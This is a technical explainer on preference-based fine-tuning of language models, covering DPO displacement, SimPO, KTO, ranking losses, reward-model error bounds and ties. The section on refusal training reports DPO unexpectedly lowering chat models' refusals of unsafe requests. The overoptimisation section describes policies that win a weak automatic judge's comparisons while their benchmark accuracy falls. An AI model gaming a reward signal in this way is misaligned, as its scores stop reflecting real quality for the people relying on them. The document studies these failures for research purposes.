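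Razin and colleagues began with the simplest case they could construct, in which a model outputs a single token indicating agreement or disagreement with a statement. They briefly fine-tuned the model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

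| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

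Displacement is harmless when probability shifts from "Yes" to another form of "yes", but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited network capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur with a single one-token example, and found similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

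DPO can raise the score of a third token more than that of the preferred token because of how a language model computes scores. The model's final layer has a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the model's current hidden vector. DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have two entries, one for negative meaning and one for how common the word is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding it to the hidden vector raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 3. "Yes" gains more because "Never" has a larger entry for negative meaning than "No", so subtracting it moves the hidden vector away from negative meaning.

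For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let S_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions in the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers ranked the pairs in two standard data sets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the UltraFeedback data, the probability of chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

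### Training a model to refuse less often

In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both refused fewer. The models already refused most of these requests before training. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and another model identified the refusals. Refusals were always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the pair when both or neither were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts.

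For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another very similar one, much as it had with "No" and "Never", and some of the lost probability went to compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting point. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate chosen responses also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

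IPO also produced displacement in these researchers' experiments, so a finite target for h does not prevent it. They did not test PPO. PPO would sample the new compliant responses from the policy and score them, so a reward model that gave unsafe answers low scores could correct the change. DPO never scores those answers unless someone adds them to the data.

The same paper notes that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, and suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The safety experiment used small models and narrow data, so its figures aren't typical of DPO. But it does show that the loss can fall while the model changes in the opposite way to what was intended.

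*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* measured the effect of a single training step. The step raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, with little effect on an unrelated response. It also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, so when the two responses in a pair are similar, their updates could interfere with each other.

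*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference policy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that discourages changes in the total probability of the two responses in a pair, so that less probability can move to responses outside the data. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

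### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but training can still push the implicit reward too far. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Adam Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and that the resulting policies often assign almost no probability even to chosen responses. This combines the problem of one-sided preferences with displacement. They also cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which implicit rewards were significantly less accurate than separate reward models on unfamiliar data.

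Experiments without a reference policy suggest that having one helps to limit this. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty works well, all three models overoptimised. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to beat its starting point. Each result comes from a single run, so the odd pattern across sizes may be due to chance.

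### What SimPO and KTO change

Çağatan and Akgün ran those experiments to understand SimPO, a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference policy. SimPO defines the reward as the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and subtracts a fixed margin γ:

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by length stops the reward from depending directly on how long the response is. Because the reward uses the policy's own probabilities, the response with the higher reward is also the one with the higher probability per token, whereas DPO's reward measures only the change from the reference policy.

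With the margin γ, the formula is no longer a true Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of beating the other, but the two chances should add up to 100%. γ is better understood as a training target for how far the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

Çağatan and Akgün show that the SimPO loss, apart from its margin and division by length, can be derived from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, just as DPO is derived from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They suggest that SimPO avoids the instability they saw in reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus because SimPO's fixed data and margin partly replace the reference policy.

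KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of comparisons, so developers can use ratings such as a thumbs-up without collecting pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO maximises a measure of how much people value a response, rather than the likelihood of their choices. The measure is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses.

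Yang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same preference data for each. The scores are win rates on two tests in which a language model judges answers to realistic requests. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its score for answer length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 23.1 |
| IPO | 20.4 | 26.9 |
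| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| CPO | 26.6 | 32.6 |

IPO scored lower than DPO even though it handles one-sided preferences better, so this advantage may matter less when developers already stop DPO early. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is smaller than the margin of error of about two points. CPO has the best scores, but its designers ran the comparison.

### How DPO compares with PPO in practice

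*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls DPO an offline method and PPO an on-policy one, because only PPO needs new responses from the policy during training. Developers can combine the two approaches by having the current policy write new pairs of responses, labelling them and running DPO again. New pairs don't guarantee good results. In the refusal experiment, each model had written both responses in every pair, and the problem arose because the two responses were similar.

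The direct comparisons from 2024 favour PPO, though not by much. Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Ivison and colleagues gained 2.5% by using PPO instead of DPO, but 8% by using better preference data. The 2026 paper recommends PPO when the data cover few of the possible responses, or when the policy needs to discover behaviour that the data don't contain. It puts PPO's compute use at four to eight times that of DPO, and recommends SimPO for most developers with moderate resources.

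These comparisons also depend on how well each team implements and tunes each method. Çağatan and Akgün tried to extend their study to the Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues had used, but could not reproduce the DPO results with the official code. With TRL, a public library for this kind of training, DPO did not beat the fine-tuned model it started from, and the results varied widely between runs. A difference of two or three points between DPO and PPO could therefore come from the implementation or the random seed, unless researchers repeat the runs and tune both methods equally well.

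## What is gained by ranking more than two responses?

Most of the training described so far uses pairs, but an annotator who has already read a prompt could rank several responses instead. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs contain much less information than the same number of separate comparisons. A loss that uses the whole ranking extracts slightly more information from it than one that splits it into pairs, but only if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model.

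### Splitting a ranking or keeping it whole

A developer can split a ranking into its pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, or use the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. For the ranking A, B, C with rewards 1, 0 and −1, multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 ≈ 0.47, while Plackett-Luce gives 0.49.

The two numbers are close, but the first is not a ranking probability, because the products for the six possible rankings add up to only 0.87. Multiplying treats the three pairwise comparisons as independent, which leaves about 13% of the probability on cycles, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The split loss also counts A above C as a third observation, even though that follows from A above B and B above C.

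The overlap is easiest to calculate when all K responses are equally good. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pick from m remaining responses then gives as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) separate comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The total for the whole ranking is 2(K − H) comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The split loss gets the equivalent of 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) comparisons from the same ranking.

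| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value in separate comparisons, split loss | Value in separate comparisons, full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows. The full likelihood has the lower asymptotic variance, so its errors are smaller once there is enough data. For limited data, their error bound is worse for the full likelihood when lists are long, but they think this is because their proof is loose.

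They also ran a simulation with three random features, lists of four or nine responses, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both methods became more accurate with more data. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four.

### How InstructGPT used rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 7, then rank sets of four to nine responses. The labelling screen encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and dropped the tied ones. The basic Plackett-Luce formula has no term for ties, so using it on the full rankings would have required extending it.

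Shuffling the pairs had caused overfitting, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch prevented this. It also reduced computation, because the network processed each response only once, so nine responses took nine passes through the network instead of 36.

Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. By the calculation above, a ranking of nine responses can hold three times as much information as a ranking of four, but both have the same total weight because the loss averages over the pairs from each prompt.

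### DPO with whole rankings

DPO can use whole rankings too. Let g(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) be the implicit reward, so that the full reward is g(y) + β log Z(x). When the annotator picks the kth response from those that remain, the Plackett-Luce probability is

Z(x)^β e^(g(yₖ)) / [Z(x)^β e^(g(yₖ)) + … + Z(x)^β e^(g(yK))].

The factor Z(x)^β cancels at each pick, just as it does for a pair, which leaves

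loss = −Σₖ log [e^(g(yₖ)) / (e^(g(yₖ)) + … + e^(g(yK)))].

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With three, each of the six orders has probability 1/6 at the start of training, because every g is zero, and the loss is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy later gives the top response a log-probability 2 nats above the reference policy's, leaves the middle one unchanged and puts the last one 3 nats below. The implicit rewards are then 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The probability of picking the top response from all three is 0.41, the probability of picking the middle one from the remaining two is 0.57, and the loss falls to 1.44.

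Each pick pushes the chosen response up and the remaining ones down. At the start of training, the net push on the three responses is in the ratio 4 : 1 : −5, so the middle response is pushed up slightly. As in ordinary DPO, the loss depends only on the gaps between implicit rewards, so all three responses can still lose probability.

If the annotator names only a favourite, the loss has just the first term. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives this version of DPO for choices from a set of any size.

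Two earlier methods used rankings differently. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), from 2023, also models a ranking as a series of picks from best to worst. But it scores each response by the policy's own average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the top response. Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO), from 2024, keeps DPO's implicit reward and takes its losses from research on ranking search results. Its main version compares pairs but gives more weight to those whose responses differ more in quality or whose order matters more to the top of the list. This version outperformed DPO in its designers' tests. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, credit both methods with showing that ranking several responses can provide richer training than isolated pairs.

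### How much whole rankings help in practice

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, tested rankings whose order was known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a detailed caption for each video, then added errors one at a time to make a chain of increasingly worse captions. The researchers trained two small vision-language models on these chains using several methods. Ordinary DPO used only the top two captions. MPO used the whole chain but treated the first caption as the winner and all the others as equal losers. Plackett-Luce DPO used the full order.

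A language model then scored the new captions out of ten for relevance, detail, order of events and fluency. Plackett-Luce DPO came first or tied for first on every measure, but it led MPO by at most 0.13 points. By comparison, ordinary DPO raised one model's relevance score on one data set from 6.29 to 7.29. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any preference data of this kind, and the order of the losing captions added little. In a human comparison on 100 videos, Plackett-Luce DPO beat MPO 53% of the time, which is too close to half to be good evidence of a difference with so few videos.

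Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt. They measured how well each trained model ranked unfamiliar responses by calculating Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.316 with ordinary DPO and 0.362 with Plackett-Luce DPO, which means it put about 66% and 68% of pairs in the right order. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with Plackett-Luce DPO, scoring 0.288 against 0.298. The DPO baseline trained on chosen and rejected responses, not on every pair in each ranking, so these results don't isolate the effect of splitting a ranking into all its pairs.

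### Preparing for the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues' main concern was that rankings can be wrong. Their method assumes that the recorded ranking might be replaced, with probability up to ρ, by whichever ranking is worst for the current policy:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(recorded ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking).

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the order from lowest implicit reward to highest. The computer therefore only has to sort the responses, rather than check, for example, all 362,880 possible orders of nine responses.

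The proof uses the change in loss when two neighbours in a ranking swap places. The swap leaves the numerators the same overall and changes only one denominator, the one for the later of the two picks. That denominator is larger if the higher-reward response has yet to be picked, and a larger denominator means a larger loss. Putting the lower-reward response first therefore always increases the loss, so repeating such swaps leads to the ascending order of reward, which has the largest loss.

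In the example with rewards 1, 0 and −1, the recorded ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the worst ranking, C, B, A, has a loss of 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. Widening the reward gaps lowers the loss for the recorded ranking but raises it for the worst one, so the robust loss discourages extreme gaps. For two responses, the robust loss is smallest when the model gives the recorded winner a 95% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.9. When one response always wins, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but the robust loss still has its minimum at this finite gap.

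The researchers tested this by corrupting the training rankings. In the most severe test, they moved a lower-ranked response to the top of every ranking. The 8-billion-parameter model's τ fell to 0.039 with ordinary DPO, 0.103 with Plackett-Luce DPO and 0.146 with the robust version at ρ = 0.05. With clean rankings, the robust version scored 0.347, slightly below the uncorrected version's 0.362.

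They also had policies write new responses during training and a reward model rank them. The table shows how often GPT-4 then preferred the policy's response to the chosen response in the data set.

| Model | ρ | Two responses per prompt (%) | Four responses per prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
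| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Without the correction, ranking four responses gave worse results than ranking two for both models. With the best setting of ρ for each model, ranking four gave better results, but by only 0.3 and 1.2 points. Most of the improvement came from the correction, which also helped with pairs.

### What longer rankings cost

Rankings can save reading time. An annotator who ranks nine responses reads nine texts, while one who compares 12 separate pairs reads 24 to provide about as much information. Ouyang and colleagues adopted rankings to collect comparisons faster. But the annotator has to keep more text in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice from 2003 that people should be asked to compare no more than seven options. A long ranking also covers only one prompt, whereas the 12 pairs could cover 12. Blume and colleagues considered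 human rankings too slow and expensive to collect at scale, which is partly why they generated theirs with a language model.

The lower ranks may also be less reliable, because bad responses often fail in ways that are hard to compare. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for a picture of an empty table, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong, and neither is clearly worse. An annotator who has to rank them would be choosing more or less at random, but the Plackett-Luce loss treats the result as a real preference.

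A developer who uses only the first few picks from a ranking loses the information in the later ones. When nine equally good responses are ranked, the full ranking gives as much information as 12.3 pairwise comparisons, and the first pick accounts for only 1.8 of them.

Longer rankings are also harder to model. *Calibrated Preference Learning* found that popular ranking models, including Plackett-Luce, are often poorly calibrated for large sets of items. It also proved that a model can be well calibrated for smaller subsets but not for whole rankings.

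### When similar responses split the vote

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that adding a response leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Xu and colleagues show that this assumption can lead training to favour the response that fewer people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Annotators choose their favourite of three responses. The majority prefers the kind that y1 and y2 belong to, and the minority prefers y3's kind. The majority splits its vote evenly, so y1 and y2 each get 30% of the choices and y3 gets 40%. The best fit gives y3 a reward ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than the other two, and the policy learns to write the minority's kind. If annotators had compared only y2 and y3, y2 would have won 60% of the time and received the higher reward.

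Xu and colleagues prove a general version for both reward models and DPO. The reference policy writes the majority's kind of response with probability ζ, and annotators pick their favourite from K of its responses. With unlimited data, training produces only the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

(ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

For pairs, this threshold is 1/2, so the majority wins. If ζ = 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.66 for four responses and 0.77 for nine. The problem is worse when the reference policy already produces mostly what the majority wants, because the majority then splits its vote between more responses.

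Another experiment tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 was also the annotator, instructed to favour informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. In that role, GPT-4 picked one of its own answers about 70% of the time, however many were on offer.

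When each training example had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. GPT-4's three answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while GPT-3.5's single answer got 30%. The published result covers one prompt, though the researchers say other prompts gave similar results.

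These examples use single choices, and full rankings would give a better result in the three-response case. Suppose the 60% majority ranks y1 and y2 above y3, in random order, and everyone else ranks y3 first. If the rankings are split into pairs, y1 and y2 each beat y3 60% of the time, which Bradley-Terry fits exactly. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood also favours y1 and y2, but it overestimates their win rate against y3 at 67%.

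With more duplicates, fitting full rankings can still produce the wrong order. If there is one response of the kind the majority prefers and four interchangeable ones of the kind the minority prefers, the full likelihood gives the majority's response a slightly lower reward than the others, although 60% of people rank it first. Splitting the rankings into pairs still gives it the higher reward. The full likelihood is more efficient when its assumptions hold, but the split loss is more robust in this example, where they fail.

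Some methods have a similar problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a policy reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward. If the majority's kind of response wins 60% of comparisons, each response of that kind should be 1.5 times as likely as each of the minority's kind. But if there are 10 ways to write the majority's kind and 100 ways to write the minority's, the policy writes the majority's kind only 13% of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since there are more ways to word them. DPO avoids the problem with pairs because it measures changes from the reference policy, so the number of possible wordings has no separate effect.

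The simplest remedy is to collect pairs, or to split rankings into pairs. Neither helps when the data are single choices from larger sets, as when a customer-service agent picks one of several suggested replies. Xu and colleagues left better algorithms for such data to future work.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions two models that economists have long used to relax the assumption. The nested logit groups similar options, so that a second bus takes most of its passengers from the first bus and few from the train. To use it for text, a developer would have to decide which responses count as similar. The mixed logit lets rewards vary from person to person.

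Some new methods still rely on the assumption. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) uses it to ensure that rankings within small batches agree with one overall order. The assumption is easier to defend there because the rankings come from task scores instead of people's choices.

A third response can also change the outcome when it is not a duplicate. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF almost always chose B, the majority's favourite, when the only options were R and B. With a third option, G, added, it almost always chose R.

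## How well can comparisons recover a reward?

Even if every response has one true reward and people choose between responses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, a developer has very little data on any one response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton, contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, or about 26,000 matches per model. In a typical preference data set, each response appears in only one comparison. Ford's condition then fails, so maximum likelihood can't give every response its own finite reward. The reward model has to learn which features people like and apply that to responses nobody has compared.

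### How fast the error shrinks

Zhu and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The vector φ describes the response with d numbers, and θ holds the weights. For a language model, φ could be the vector at the last token, with everything below the scalar head frozen. After n comparisons, maximum likelihood gives weights for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

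root-mean-square error in the reward gap ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The error is the fitted gap minus the true gap, averaged over the pairs in the data. C is a constant, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. With the 1,280 features of the GPT-2 reward model described earlier and 60,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.15. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 4 to the 1,280.

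The remaining symbol, γ, is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, where p is the probability of a win. It equals 0.25 if all pairs are evenly matched and 0.018 if reward gaps can reach 4. Lopsided pairs make the bound worse because their outcomes are nearly certain, so each comparison reveals little about the size of the gap.

In practice, developers also train the network that produces φ. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on fixed text embeddings also converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, if the reward is smooth enough. Neither result guarantees accuracy on pairs unlike those in the training data.

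### When more data does not help

A small example from Zhu and colleagues shows how serious that gap can be. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. Nobody compares D with anything, but D's lead over C depends on the same weight as A's lead over B, so the data determine it well. The first weight depends only on the single comparison of B with C. B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. A and B then look better than C and D, so a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward chooses A or B, both of which are at least 1 point worse than D.

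Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. For large n it is about 0.27. The example is extreme because the second pair gets only one comparison, however large the data set grows. If that pair got even 1% of the comparisons, enough data would fix the problem. But a language model can write many kinds of response that are rare or absent in the comparisons, so parts of its reward may be based on equally little evidence.

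To address this, Zhu and colleagues use pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. If n = 10,001, the standard error is about 0.02 for the second weight and at least 2 for the first. Subtracting two standard errors from each fitted reward leaves D at about 0.06. A's fitted reward is at most about 1.5 under their limits on the weights, so the subtraction lowers it to −2.5 or less. C stays at zero because all its features are zero, so the pessimistic policy correctly picks D.

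With pessimism, the loss in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, the data must cover the features of the best responses well but need not cover the bad ones. For a neural network, nobody can calculate the set of plausible rewards exactly. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy near the kinds of response people have compared.

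### Overoptimisation

If the policy moves too far from its starting point, it produces responses that the reward model overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on comparisons it labelled, then optimised policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence K from the starting policy grew, the gold reward first rose in proportion to √K and then fell. They also varied the amount of preference data, but found no simple rule for its effect.

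Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement in reward from M comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is expected to be no more than s√(2 log 2M) above the average. This limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The KL budget separately limits the improvement to s√(2K). They conclude that K should grow with log M, since a larger budget risks overoptimisation.

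Independence is a strong assumption because it means that comparing some responses reveals nothing about the others. But in the example from Zhu and colleagues, comparisons of A with B revealed D's lead over C, so the formula needs experimental support.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns clearly diminish fast, but the evidence for √log M comes mainly from the larger proxies, where statistical tests favoured it. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two to a thousand, so the results don't separate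 the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts.

DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL budgets, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on new responses that an automatic judge labelled during training. With a weak judge, policies could win more than 90% of that judge's comparisons with their starting model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. Stronger judges led to smaller trade-offs.

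### Does the sigmoid matter?

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a reward model to predict how often one response beats another. Sun and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need to do this. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order, which any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves.

The sigmoid can be replaced with the weaker assumption that annotators choose the better response with a probability that rises with the reward gap. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy it. Under this assumption, there is a theorem that a reward model that agrees closely enough with the labels will usually agree with the true order too. However, the theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of labels, and the InstructGPT reward model agreed with 72%, so the case for abandoning the sigmoid on human data has to rest on experiments.

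Some uses of a reward also depend on more than order. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A policy that splits evenly between A and C has the same average reward as one that always writes B. Raising A's reward to 3 preserves the order but makes the first policy better. RLHF maximises average reward, so the spacing between rewards affects the result. The argument that order is enough therefore fits best-of-N selection better than PPO.

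Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier instead. It predicts whether the annotator chose a response, taking one response at a time, and the log odds of that prediction are used as the reward. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this works with standard tools such as decision trees.

More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each before and after supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model labelled the comparisons, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and each trained model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which may help explain why it worked so well on the carefully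 filtered data behind Skywork-Reward-V2. The trained models were small and used fixed embeddings, so the comparison may come out differently when developers fine-tune a whole language model.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

In the same experiments, reward models learned more from comparisons of responses to different prompts. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make more mistakes. Responses to different prompts typically differ more in reward. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model pick the better response 67.5% of the time if the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and 77.8% of the time if the standard deviation is 2.

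To test this explanation, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked ones or the best and the worst. Comparing responses across prompts helped a great deal with the middle pairs but made little difference with the extreme ones. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps close to those of the middle pairs, so ordinary data sets could also benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

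People may find it much harder to compare a poem with a tax answer, each judged by the standards of its kind, than to compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model can easily compare the poem with the tax answer because it gives each a number. But if the model learned from comparisons within prompts, its scores include an arbitrary offset for each prompt that human judgments wouldn't share.

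### Ties

Two long-established extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties a probability. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that judges notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold α, so

P(y1 ≻ y2) = σ(r1 − r2 − α).

The chance that y2 wins has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970, Davidson kept Luce's rule that the odds of a win against a loss are e^(r1 − r2), and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

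P(y1 ≻ y2) = e^(r1) / (e^(r1) + e^(r2) + 2ν e^((r1 + r2)/2)).

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets α = ln 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With a reward gap of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time and ties 25% under Rao-Kupper, compared with 53% and 39% under Davidson.

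Both formulas work with DPO because they depend only on the difference in reward. Developers usually discard near-ties instead, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues tested whether near-ties could be useful in two translation tasks and one summarisation task. Standard DPO, which needs a winner for every pair, performed worse when they added near-ties. With either tie formula, DPO did about as well as standard DPO without the near-ties and stayed closer to the reference policy. Staying closer makes sense because a tie has a target margin of zero, which keeps the odds between the two responses the same as under the reference policy.

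Standard DPO trained only on clear pairs tended to predict a near-certain winner even when two responses were almost equal. The ties in these experiments were defined by automatic scores and DPO's own margins, so ties reported by people could behave differently. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, which also pulls the margin towards zero and needs no new formula.

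### Other kinds of noise

If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, fitting each pair separately with the plain sigmoid gives an estimate of 1.7 for a true reward gap of 2 and 2.6 for a gap of 4. The estimates for two gaps of 2 no longer add up to the estimate for a gap of 4, so Bradley-Terry can't fit all the pairs exactly. The better response in each pair still wins most of the time, so the data still show the order.

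Noise that differs between raters can do more damage. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater with ability a picks the better response with probability σ(a × gap). Suppose A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 2. Careful raters with a = 2 compare A with C, while careless ones with a = 0.5 compare B with C. A single Bradley-Terry model estimates the gaps as 2 and 1, and wrongly ranks A above B. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents this reversal, because every pair then gets the same mixture of abilities.

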